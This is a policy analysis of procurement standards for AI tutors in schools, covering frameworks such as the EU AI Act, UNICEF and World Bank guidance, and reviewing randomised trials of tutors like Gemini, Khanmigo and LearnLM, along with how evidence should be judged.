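Countries may adopt, change or set aside the Commonwealth of Learning's template, but it defines a minimum baseline for any public system that uses education data or produces material for learners. The baseline includes a stated level of service when the internet is down, tamper-evident logs and a record of which version of the model was running. For services that send data to an outside cloud, the template lists contract terms that most of the other frameworks lack. The ministry should be able to end the contract, retrieve its data and have the supplier's copy securely deleted. It should also know which subcontractors handle the data and have the right to audit the system and commission an independent evaluation.

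The template requires a teacher to approve any output before learners see it, and the software enforces this with an approval gate. This works for a worksheet, but a pupil talking with a tutor would have to wait for a teacher to approve each reply. The requirement therefore effectively rules out live AI tutors, even though the same document suggests a competition to build a mathematics tutor that runs without internet. The template describes a system for supporting teachers, and its suggested first-year indicators cover teachers' use, language coverage, response times and training, but not what pupils learn.

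The World Bank's 2022 *Knowledge Pack* covers how to buy educational technology but has nothing specific on conversational tutors. Its most useful advice here is to describe the function the buyer needs and let bidders propose the technology. It also recommends studying the market before writing the tender and counting the full cost of owning a system, not just the purchase price. It favors a thorough market study followed by a simple request for bids over a two-stage tender, which would let a ministry test proposed solutions before signing but which it considers too slow and complex for most clients. Haryana's single tender, which includes a month-long proof of concept, is a middle course.

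*Public procurement* (Vidal, 2023), written for the OECD, compared what governments in 29 education systems required before AI tutors became a serious option. Central governments bought at least some digital tools in 21 of them, and nine kept lists of approved products from which schools could choose. Only eight had binding criteria for what schools or local authorities bought. All eight covered security, and a few added equity of access, sustainability or the ability to exchange data with other systems, but none had binding criteria for learning. France had one of the clearer checks, a public gateway between schools and suppliers through which the ministry set conditions and awarded a security label.

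In the United States, districts usually sign the contracts, but states can influence what districts buy. The *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) from Bellwether, an education non-profit, focuses on learning and leaves safety and cybersecurity to other guides. It advises states to decide which outcome matters before writing a tender, and to require vendors to name the teaching problem their tool solves. It says vendors should also explain how the tool preserves "productive struggle", the effort a pupil must make to learn, and disclose their test results, including the checks they run when a model or its instructions change.

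American federal law sorts evidence for school programmes into four tiers, and Bellwether recommends the lower two for AI tools that change quickly. The lowest, "demonstrates a rationale", requires a well-founded reason to expect results and an effort to study them, so a vendor can meet it before anyone has measured an effect. That may be fair for entry to a pilot, but it is weak support for a statewide contract. Bellwether also wants states to ask how a vendor is funded and what happens if it closes or a competitor buys it. Contracts should settle who owns the logs of pupils' conversations, because a district that loses them may find it hard to leave the vendor.

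### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only legally binding framework discussed here. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in education. Whether a tutor counts as high-risk depends on what a school does with its output. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tutor that gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty of exercises should normally fall outside the category. A system is high-risk if it marks work that counts towards a final grade or assigns pupils to a beginner or advanced course.

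An AI tutor can easily become high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. If the teacher uses that report to help decide grades, the assistant becomes high-risk, although a pupil might notice no difference from an ordinary tutor. A supplier that adds a progress report to a tutor, or a ministry that uses a tutor in a new way, could therefore take on legal duties it had not planned for.

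Those duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), so some of their examples may change.

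A lighter duty already applies to ordinary tutors. Providers must mark AI-generated text, sound, images and video in a form that other software can detect. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that reach the market from that day on, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. The marking may help a teacher's software recognise copied answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers are right. Ministries outside the EU can't enforce the Act, but they can ask a supplier that also sells in Europe for whatever documents it has prepared there.

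### Do strict standards shut out small firms?

A local company with six employees may know the curriculum and the pupils' language better than any multinational, but it is less able to pay for a randomised trial, a child psychologist, a safeguarding dashboard and a lawyer. These costs are largely fixed, so a large supplier can spread them over millions of pupils. The World Bank warns against requiring many years' experience and a large turnover, because such requirements can "kill the participation of innovative firms". Haryana's scoring of past government work was a step towards this kind of requirement.

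The objection is right about eligibility rules on finances and past contracts, but weaker against tests of the product. A small firm can provide everything a committee needs to score lessons for accuracy or put the same 200 pupil questions to every tutor. The objection is partly right about demands for paperwork, because a company with a compliance department can always produce more of it.

UNICEF's *EdTech for Good Framework* (2026) offers a way to match the evidence required of a firm to its stage of development. Evaluators have used the framework on more than 1,000 tools since its launch in November 2024, and the new version has 38 questions relevant to AI. For each question, it describes basic, intermediate and advanced evidence. A young firm might explain and document its approach, while an established one would normally show outside review or sustained use. The optional scoring scheme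 awards points for evidence that suits the firm's stage, so simpler evidence can still score well. But UNICEF says that expectations on safety and legality apply at every stage, and buyers can set knock-out criteria, such as excluding any firm without a child-protection policy.

That seems the right standard not to relax, because a distressed pupil is in no less danger when the supplier is small. A ministry can lower the cost of compliance without lowering the standard by providing a shared filter and alert service, or by paying for the classroom test. It can also let a firm with little evidence into a small pilot and ask for more evidence before expanding the pilot. None of these frameworks comes with a count of the small firms that entered or gave up under it, so the number of good products that strict standards exclude is unknown.

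### What the frameworks leave out

The table compares what each framework asks for on five of the points a ministry would want to settle before signing.

| Framework | Evidence of learning | Tutor behaviour | Language | Exit terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdTech Tulna | None; Haryana added a four-week classroom test | Teaching design; AI criteria unfinished | No separate cluster | None | State committees, once a tender adopts it |
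| English standards | Evidence for claims, no minimum | Detailed | Filter must work in several languages | None | None specific to the standards; certification under discussion |
| World Bank | None | None | None | Exit strategy, portable systems | None for the guidance itself |
| Commonwealth of Learning | None | Teacher approves all output for learners | Coverage of local languages | Detailed | None; optional template |
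| Bellwether | Lower two US tiers acceptable | Vendor explains how pupils still make an effort | Separate results for pupils learning English | Data ownership, plan for vendor's closure | None, unless a state or district adopts it |
| UNICEF | Scaled to the firm's stage | Questions on how the AI behaves and its limits | Fit with local language | Included among its questions | None; not a certification |
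| EU AI Act | None for ordinary tutors | Marking of AI output | None | None | Public authorities |

The enforcement column is the emptiest, and even the checks that exist may not be independent. The EDDS Institute told a UK parliamentary committee that certification schemes and procurement frameworks rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent testing of how systems behave. SETDA's *EdTech Quality Indicators Guide* (2025), written for American state officials, treats a signed pledge as a weaker signal than a proven record or third-party validation. The *EdTech quality frameworks and standards review* found so little detail about the research behind the frameworks themselves that it was hard to tell how far they rest on evidence.

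Most cells in the evidence of learning column are empty or contain a requirement that a supplier could meet without a trial, and no framework sets a minimum gain. The language column has more entries, but they concern filters, the coverage of materials or general fit. None sets a pass mark for how accurately a tutor must explain mathematics in Hausa or Kinyarwanda, so a ministry that needs one will have to write its own.

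## Do AI tutors raise learning?

AI tutors have raised test scores by a useful amount in some trials and hardly at all in others. The largest gains, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations (SD), come from programmes in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana in which schools set aside time for the tutor. In a Tennessee trial that ran for two school years, pupils gained less than 0.1 SD a year, and most seldom wrote to the tutor.

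Good evidence on AI in schools is recent. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) identified 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of more than 800, and none of the 20 studied pupils in American schools. The November update (Stanford SCALE, 2026) raised the count to 52, including five new studies of American pupils. Fesler and colleagues found that pupils did better work while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. A ministry should therefore look for trials that test pupils without the software.

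### Tutors in ordinary lesson time

In Sierra Leone, pupils used the tutor during their regular maths periods, so they got no extra lessons. Google and Fab AI randomly assigned classes within each grade at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District either to use Guided Learning, a mode in which Gemini asks guiding questions, or to keep their usual lessons. Teachers in the first group were supposed to use it in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours, but their classes averaged about 15.

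The lessons depended heavily on the teacher, who set the objectives, wrote the first prompt for pupils to type, and led a class discussion at the end. In between, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer while the teacher walked round helping. Teachers in both groups had attended the same one-day training. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults. In a national programme, the ministry would have to provide these monitors itself.

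The reported gain of 0.258 SD is adjusted for pupils' scores before the trial. Some adjustment is fair, because the Gemini classes happened to start about 0.17 SD behind. Without adjustment, the estimate for everyone who took the final test is 0.216 SD, and its confidence interval includes zero.

The whole gain also came from grade 8, where it was about 0.35 SD. Grade 7 pupils with Gemini finished about 0.08 SD behind their control group. Google and Fab AI report this split in an appendix. The trial had only 16 grade 7 classes, so the small loss may be due to chance. Still, the average gives a ministry little reason to expect gains for younger pupils.

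The usual figure of 1,763 pupils counts everyone who sat at least one test. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public register where researchers record their trial plans, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 who took both tests. Those 1,423 are 92 per cent of the pupils tested at the start, a good follow-up rate. According to the registry entry, dropping out was unrelated to a pupil's group. But in Google and Fab AI's own analysis, pupils in Gemini classes were about 3 percentage points more likely to stay until the end, a statistically significant difference. This probably matters little, because even if all of those extra pupils had scored two SDs above the rest, they would have raised the Gemini average by only about 0.07 SD.

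Google made the tutor and led both the research collaboration and the writing of the report. Its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation helped pay for the work, and Fab AI ran the evaluation. The team registered its analysis plan and hired a separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the trial period and half covered broader mathematics. These are good safeguards, but a trial by researchers with no tutor to sell would be stronger evidence. Google also replaced the base model after six weeks, so the result can't be attributed to any single version of Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that more trials are under way in other countries.

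The trial in Tennessee also used existing lesson time, but it was longer and more independent. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, where pupils who are behind in maths attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades spent the session practising on Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo was set to coach pupils instead of giving them answers. Khan Academy advised on the platform and supplied usage data, but did not design or run the study.

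The comparison was demanding because pupils in the other grades attended the same daily sessions, in groups of about four to eight, and in 14 of the 18 schools they used other maths software at least some of the time. Relative to those pupils, Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores on the district's regular maths test by about 0.06 SD over a school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD for the second, when pupils practised more.

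Oreopoulos and Low also estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for the whole second year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, wants to "anchor on" that figure. But the lower figure is better for planning because it includes pupils who had caught up and left the remedial sessions, as some would in any real programme.

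The researchers concluded that pupils would probably have gained as much from Khan Academy without the AI tutor. They had no group that used Khan Academy alone, so they relied on a separate, non-randomised study of the same exercises and the same test. Pupils in that study gained about 0.005 SD per hour of practice on average, and nearly 0.009 SD in the classes that used their time best. The Tennessee pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour. Khanmigo may have added to the gains of the pupils who used it, but the test scores show no evidence of this.

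### Extra sessions in Nigeria and Ghana

In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, the pupils with an AI tutor also got more teaching time than the control group. The trial ran in June and July 2024 at nine public schools in Benin City, with pupils of about 15 in their first year of senior secondary school. A lottery decided who could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. These pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher supplied the opening prompt and kept them on task. They attended 72 per cent of the sessions on average, or about 13 hours.

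The well-known 0.31 SD gain comes from a test that combined English with questions about AI and digital skills. Pupils in the programme were also 0.31 SD ahead on the AI questions alone, which could be expected after six weeks of using a chatbot. In English alone, the gain was 0.24 SD. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's English exam, which covered the whole year's work. This is the study's most convincing result because the schools set the exam independently of the project.

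Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the lottery completed the researchers' test (64 per cent of those offered the programme and 50 per cent of the control group). If the missing pupils differed between the groups, the remaining pupils are no longer comparable. The World Bank's researchers therefore recalculated the result after removing the surplus of tutored pupils, first from the top scorers and then from the bottom. The gain remained positive both times. When they left out the largest school, which had a third of the pupils, the overall effect fell to 0.16 SD and was only weakly significant. A later World Bank check reproduced every table and figure in the paper, which rules out errors in running the code but doesn't address the possible bias from missing pupils.

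The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effects of the prompts, the teachers and the pupils' work together. It argues that the chatbot must have played a central part, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little and these groups averaged 30 pupils. That is a reasonable guess, but a third group with the same teachers and hours but ordinary textbooks would have tested it. The paper proposes a similar comparison for future work. Until someone runs it, a supplier can cite the Nigerian study as evidence for an after-school programme that includes a chatbot, but not for the chatbot alone.

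A Ghanaian trial of Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor, found a gain of about 0.36 SD. According to summaries by the World Bank and by Oreopoulos and Low, the study covered eleven schools, and pupils with the tutor had a phone for about an hour a week, split between two sessions at school. They studied independently, so the result suggests that a tutor can help without a teacher leading the lesson if the school sets aside the time. The comparison pupils did not have Rori, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice rather than the conversation, as in Nigeria.

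### How an AI tutor compares with a human one

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google and Eedi (2025), compares an AI tutor with human tutors, whereas the trials above compare one with ordinary schooling. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When they answered a question wrongly on Eedi, a British maths platform, they got either a written hint or a text chat. Each chat was randomly assigned to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

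Immediately after receiving help, 93.0 per cent of pupils with LearnLM answered the same question correctly, compared with 91.2 per cent with a human tutor and 65.4 per cent with a written hint. The first question of the next topic was a harder test of whether they had learned anything lasting, and 66.2 per cent of pupils with LearnLM answered it correctly, compared with 60.7 per cent with a human tutor and 56.2 per cent with a hint. Google and Eedi emphasise LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on this question, but the interval around it runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better. The evidence that LearnLM outperformed written hints is much stronger.

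For a ministry, the trial's main limitation is that human tutors reviewed LearnLM's drafts. Tutors approved about three quarters of them unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, and a review of all 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Tutors stepped in on the rest, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. The trial therefore supports AI-assisted human tutoring, but is weaker evidence for a chatbot that works alone. Oreopoulos and Low add that Eedi presented the tutor to pupils as a human. Pupils might try harder for a person than for a program, in which case an openly artificial tutor could do worse.

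Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 pupils at ten UK schools, who would use the system for 12 weeks and then take STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. One group gets recorded content, one gets human tutors, and two get AI tutors, one of which also receives information about the pupil's earlier work. Eedi promised results for summer 2026. Human tutors again check every AI message, so this trial won't show how the AI performs unsupervised either. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the planned sample of 1,200 gave only a 59 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI versions, so a small but useful difference could exist even if the trial finds none.

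### What adaptive software achieved in India

Personalised adaptive learning (PAL) software had good results before chatbots arrived. Adam and Lester report a gain of 0.43 SD for the programme in Andhra Pradesh's government schools, which takes slightly less time each week than Google asked for in Sierra Leone. An earlier after-school PAL programme in India, which the World Bank cites, raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi in four and a half months.

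These are among the best results for such software. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual range for maths practice programs at 0.05 to 0.20 SD, with larger gains where the software replaces especially weak teaching. Even so, the Indian results set a standard for suppliers of AI tutors, because a ministry could buy adaptive exercises without a language model. None of the trials described here compares adaptive exercises alone with the same exercises plus a conversational tutor, so they don't show how much the conversation adds.

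### When pupils can ignore the tutor

An AI tutor usually waits for pupils to ask something, and many don't. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. These pupils had free access to Khanmigo in sessions they had to attend, with a teacher in the room. Although 96 per cent wrote to it at least once, the typical pupil sent it nothing on two thirds of the days they practised, and turned to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

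Even when pupils did write, they rarely had much of a conversation. About 39 per cent of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number without an explanation, and another 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A tutor that asks questions will get short replies, so bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign. But advertisements for AI tutors tend to promise that pupils can explain their confusion to a patient listener, and few pupils used Khanmigo that way.

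Younger children used a literacy tutor even less. In two American districts serving poor communities, schools expected primary pupils to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. When researchers assigned human tutors to encourage some of the children, use rose but reading scores did not. Robinson, who led the study, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that this doesn't mean the AI tutor fails to teach: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

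Better design might fix these faults. A tutor could start the conversation itself, speak aloud, or remember what the pupil found difficult last week. Khan Academy has moved in this direction, after its leaders acknowledged that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most pupils. In January 2026 it made the chat window open automatically soon after the page loaded, but the Tennessee researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote. A bigger redesign, in which Khanmigo joins in throughout the exercises, reached schools only after the trial ended. It may work better, but it is untested, which is a reason to run a trial before buying it.

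More use isn't always better. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that pupils in Türkiye who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored 0.19 SD below the control group on a later exam without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* covers 2,379 undergraduates at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. The tutor may have drawn students away from the course's other work, which a class of 13-year-olds would have much less freedom to skip. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions its main finding. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts it with a study in which a little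 AI maths practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Use of the tool | Comparison | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | About 15 hours of maths lessons over nine weeks | Usual maths lessons | 0.26 SD | No gain in grade 7; maker led the research |
| Nigeria | About 13 hours after school over six weeks | No extra sessions | 0.24 SD in English | Extra teaching time; many pupils missed the test |
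| Ghana | About an hour a week at school | Pupils without the tutor | 0.36 SD | Effects of practice and conversation mixed |
| Tennessee | About 30 minutes of practice a week for two years | Remedial sessions, often with other software | 0.06 SD a year | No group with the same software minus AI |
| United Kingdom | A chat after a wrong answer | Human tutors | 5.5 percentage points, possibly zero | Humans checked every message |
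| Andhra Pradesh (PAL) | Two 40-minute sessions a week | Pupils without the software | 0.43 SD | No evidence about conversation |

Differences in usage explain only part of the gap in results between Tennessee and the African trials. In Sierra Leone, each hour with Gemini raised scores by about 0.016 SD. In Nigeria, each 90-minute session raised them by about 0.031 SD, or 0.02 SD an hour. Both rates are two to three times the gain from an hour of Khan Academy practice in Tennessee. An SD represents a different spread of scores in each study, so these rates are only a rough guide.

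The comparison groups probably matter more. Remedial pupils in Tennessee already learned in small groups with an adult and usually some software, so Khanmigo had little room to improve their learning. In Sierra Leone qualified teachers are scarce, so a fluent explanation of fractions may have been a bigger change. Teachers in the trial said that Gemini had taught them new ways to present familiar topics, which could help their pupils even in lessons that don't use it. The same product could therefore do more good in a poorly staffed school system than in a rich one, though it would need reliable electricity, working devices and a trained teacher.

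Another likely cause is who controls the use of the tutor. In Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around Gemini, so pupils could hardly avoid talking to it. In Tennessee pupils had guaranteed practice time but decided for themselves whether to talk to the tutor. Two trials in different countries can't prove that teacher-led use is better, but the pattern fits the results for the literacy tutor, and Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as no less essential than Gemini's. A ministry that buys the licences without the lesson plans, training and timetable slot would be buying something the Sierra Leone trial did not test.

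Extra teaching time may account for much of the Nigerian result and some of the Ghanaian one, but it can't explain the result in Sierra Leone, where the tutor replaced ordinary lessons. Some control classes there may have worked harder than usual. One teacher reported organising extra lessons to help a control class keep up, which would have made Gemini's measured effect smaller.

Short trials also test pupils while the technology is new to them. Sierra Leonean teachers described children rushing to class and asking for more time with Gemini, but that enthusiasm may fade by the second year. The World Bank's researchers don't know whether the Nigerian gains lasted beyond the six weeks. They nevertheless projected a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD over a full school year, depending on attendance, by assuming that every further session would add as much as the earlier ones. A gain of 2.2 SD would take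 a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 99th percentile. No trial here found a gain close to that, and a ministry should not use the figure in a business case.

The choice of test also affects the measured gain. A test that closely follows the tutored lessons will detect learning that a broad exam misses, so a project's own test tends to show a larger gain. The difference was small in Nigeria, where the gain was 0.24 SD on the project's English questions and 0.21 SD on the school exam. Eedi's first trial measured success with a single multiple-choice question on its own platform, which is one reason the STAR Maths results will be more useful. The Tennessee study used a national test that the district already gave every pupil, and scores on such tests change slowly.

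Finally, the trials recruited different pupils. In Nigeria, about half of the eligible pupils asked to join, and only they entered the lottery. A compulsory programme would also include pupils who were not interested. The volunteers did not have clearly stronger earlier exam results, but those results don't measure enthusiasm for staying after school. The Tennessee trial selected pupils because they were behind, and they had less choice about attending.

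### Which pupils gain most

Pupils who are already ahead have tended to gain the most. In Sierra Leone, the estimated effect was 0.25 SD for a pupil who started at the average, about 0.45 SD for one who started one SD above it, and only about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below it. In Nigeria, pupils with better earlier marks also gained more, as did those from better-off homes. The World Bank found gains there at every level of earlier performance, so weaker pupils benefited too, but fell further behind their classmates.

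In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of pupils, but their estimates were only precise enough to rule out large differences. All the pupils had also started out behind, so the study can't show how Khanmigo would affect the gap between weak and strong pupils across a whole school.

One explanation is that pupils have to read a conversational tutor's replies and put their difficulty into words, which is hardest for those who understand least. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers all play a part, but their data only partly support this. Teachers described children who struggled with the reading and called for help "from all angles", yet pupils with low reading scores gained about as much in maths as the others. Teachers often paired a strong pupil with a weak one, which may have hidden the problem. In Nigeria,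 the researchers heard that some poorer pupils had barely used a computer before, so they spent part of their six weeks learning to use one.

The evidence on whether girls gain more than boys is mixed. In Nigeria they gained considerably more, but the sample included a girls-only school that had done badly before the programme, and the researchers advise caution. In Sierra Leone girls gained slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

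Google and Fab AI describe the advantage for stronger pupils as a failing and want later trials to reverse it. This is a practical problem for ministries because governments usually justify spending on tutors by pointing to children who have fallen behind, and an average gain of 0.25 SD could come mainly from pupils who would have passed anyway. The trials also reached few of the most disadvantaged children. The Nigerian team chose schools that already had computer labs, all in one city, and Google left out some classes with many pupils under 13, the minimum age for using Gemini in the trial.

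## What evidence should a bidder supply, and what should be measured after signing?

Few suppliers can show a trial like the ones in Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Hundreds of AI products for education are in use in low- and middle-income countries, but few report any evidence, according to *The future is Africa*, a joint World Bank post with staff of Fab AI and the Gates Foundation. A ministry that requires a randomised trial with every bid may receive no bids. If it asks only for "evidence", suppliers will submit whatever they have, from satisfaction surveys to leaderboard scores.

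### Four kinds of evaluation

"Evaluation" can mean different things in a bid. The Center for Global Development points out that technologists usually mean checks on a model's performance and safety, while economists mean measuring whether people end up better off. Its *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) therefore separates four levels, which for an AI tutor correspond to the model, the product, how pupils use it and what they learn. AI-for-Education, an initiative whose founder also runs Fab AI, divides the work similarly in *Quality Assurance in AI including Benchmarking of Gender Bias*.

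A model evaluation gives the AI system a fixed set of inputs and scores its replies. Under the playbook, an evaluation of a tutor covers both the base model and the supplier's tutoring layer. The minimum is 30 to 50 typical exchanges with ideal replies written out, two or three scoring rubrics (at least one about safety) and a pass mark set in advance. A test this small will catch a tutor that gets fractions badly wrong, but it can't rank two decent ones. If a tutor handles 45 of 50 exchanges well, its true success rate could be between about 79 and 96 per cent. The test also can't show whether a bored 13-year-old would read the replies.

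Product evaluation measures whether people start using the tutor and come back to it. A ministry should ask for both figures as a share of all pupils who had access, because a supplier that counts only active users can make almost any product look popular. Heavy use can also mislead. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* describes FarmerChat, an advice service for small farmers, whose users had longer sessions when they engaged with its visual stories, perhaps because the stories interested them or perhaps because they were confused.

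The next level of evidence is whether the tutor changes what pupils do, for example whether they try a problem before asking for help. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) used about 10,000 pieces of student programming work to check whether students acted on an AI tutor's feedback. This shows which hints students follow, but a student who follows a hint today may not remember it next month. The playbook would add a short survey, an independent check of the supplier's figures and at least one early sign of harm.

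Only the last kind, an impact evaluation, compares pupils' learning with that of pupils who didn't have the tutor, and pupils have to take the test without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 American undergraduates wrote essays with or without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 SD higher. A week later, when nobody had AI, the group was still 0.24 SD ahead, but students who had let the AI write for them had lost their advantage. A supplier's figures on the quality of work pupils produce with its tutor therefore don't show how much those pupils have learned.

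Impact evaluations are slow and expensive, and they don't by themselves explain a disappointing result. IDinsight, a research organisation that advises governments, argues in *Bringing implementation science to AI* for studying delivery alongside the four levels. If the tablets stayed locked in a cupboard, nobody can judge the tutor from a finding of zero effect.

| Evaluation | With the bid | During a pilot | At national scale |
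|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores for the exact version on offer, plus the ministry's own test | Local teachers review real conversations | The same test at every change of version |
| Product | Use as a share of all pupils with access | Weekly use in pilot schools | Routine reports by district |
| Use | Findings from earlier schools, if any | Attempts before help, and one sign of harm | Sampled logs and short surveys |
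| Learning | Every existing trial, including poor results, or a reasoned case and consent to a future trial | Tests without the tutor, mainly to check that testing works | A randomised comparison |

J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* supports this staging. J-PAL is a network of economists who run randomised trials, yet it advises funders to avoid premature requests for them. Brookings' *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* likewise argues for moving beyond an "RCT or nothing" mindset. But a delayed trial may never happen, since a supplier with 5,000 schools under contract has little reason to risk a bad result. The ministry can prevent this by writing the trial and its budget into the contract. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells departments to set aside resources for evaluation while they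 are still planning delivery.

### What a high score on the Pedagogy Benchmark means

Suppliers may also cite a benchmark made for education. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions from exams that Chile's education ministry set for teachers between 2017 and 2023. After removing duplicates, unclear questions and anything specific to Chile, the researchers kept 920 questions on general teaching and 223 on special needs. One question describes four preschool children and asks which one is communicating a property of something natural. The answer is the girl who rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly".

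The 97 models Lelièvre and colleagues tested scored from 28 to 89 per cent on the general questions, against an estimated 50 per cent for Chilean teachers. The comparison is rough because they didn't have teachers' results for individual questions and used average marks for whole exams instead. They also dropped about a tenth of the questions after noticing that most models got them wrong and finding faults in them. That was probably right, but it raised the models' scores while the teachers' estimate was still based on the full exams.

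The benchmark tests whether a model recognises good teaching in a list of four options. It doesn't test the model's own teaching or the tutoring layer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark in 2025, was the base model in both grades for most of the Sierra Leone trial, yet grade 8 gained and grade 7 did not.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 models transcripts of American primary maths lessons and asked them to rate the teaching. They compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much each teacher's pupils had gained over the year, after allowing for their starting point. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers. Models whose ratings were closer to the observers' were no better at picking out the classes that learned more, and were often worse. Giving more weight to models with high scores on pedagogy benchmarks didn't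 improve the match with learning, and frequently made it worse.

Rating a lesson differs from tutoring, and the target was noisy. In earlier research, even trained observers' scores had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.18 with pupils' gains. The study therefore doesn't prove that a high-scoring model tutors badly, but it gives a ministry good reason to discount a bid whose main evidence is that one AI system gave another high marks for teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, also warns that an AI judge's marks, a simulated pupil's replies and real people's results on a delayed test are not interchangeable.

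The Pedagogy Benchmark can still help a developer choose among small, cheap models, whose scores vary widely, and a very low score should prompt questions. But the benchmark's questions and answers are now public, so future models may have been trained on them. A ministry shouldn't give a bid extra credit for scoring a few percentage points higher.

### Evidence from another place

Suppose a supplier offers a ministry a maths tutor for grade 5 pupils to use at home, on a parent's phone and in the national language, and cites the Sierra Leone trial as evidence. Almost nothing about the offer matches the trial. The pupils who gained in the trial were older and worked in pairs in lessons led by a teacher. Some of what they learned may have come from arguing with each other, and a child alone with a phone has neither a teacher nor a partner. If the language also differs, the tutor may explain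 less clearly or make more mistakes.

Officials should therefore ask for six facts about any trial in a bid, and compare each with their own plan: the pupils' age, the language, the subject, what the teacher did, how many pupils shared a device, and which version of the product they used. Barron, in *People-centred AI in education*, suggests similar checks from her work on World Bank programmes. She would look at the place, the people and the product, including whether there is electricity and whether anyone has tested the tool with its intended users. She doesn't rank these checks, and there is no formula for how much to discount a trial that matches the plan on only four of the six facts. The teacher's role probably deserves the most weight. In the first Eedi trial, human tutors checked every message, which no ministry will pay for across a whole country.

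The comparison group also matters, as the contrast between Tennessee and Sierra Leone suggests. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* notes that many trials let pupils decide how long to study, so the results combine a tutor's effect on study time with how much it teaches per hour.

Strong evidence about AI tutors can still be of little use to a school system if it comes from very different learners. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning directly in 2,383 people who received AI tutoring, human tutoring or none before answering questions from the GRE, the admissions test for American graduate schools. On average, the AI tutors matched expert human tutors. That result is impressive for GRE preparation, but it reveals little about how well AI tutoring would work for a 12-year-old who reads slowly and shares a tablet.

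### A trial of last year's model

The version is the hardest of the six facts to match, because the supplier has usually replaced the base model by the time a ministry reads a trial. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of trials in mathematics, lists the year of the technology beside each publication date. A study of 943 secondary pupils published in June 2025 had tested technology from 2023, and another study published in June 2026 had tested technology from 2024.

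Officials have good reason to demand a new trial when a tutor's base model or instructions change, since either change can alter how it teaches. If they accept old trials without question, a firm can keep citing one good result for a product that now has little in common with the one tested.

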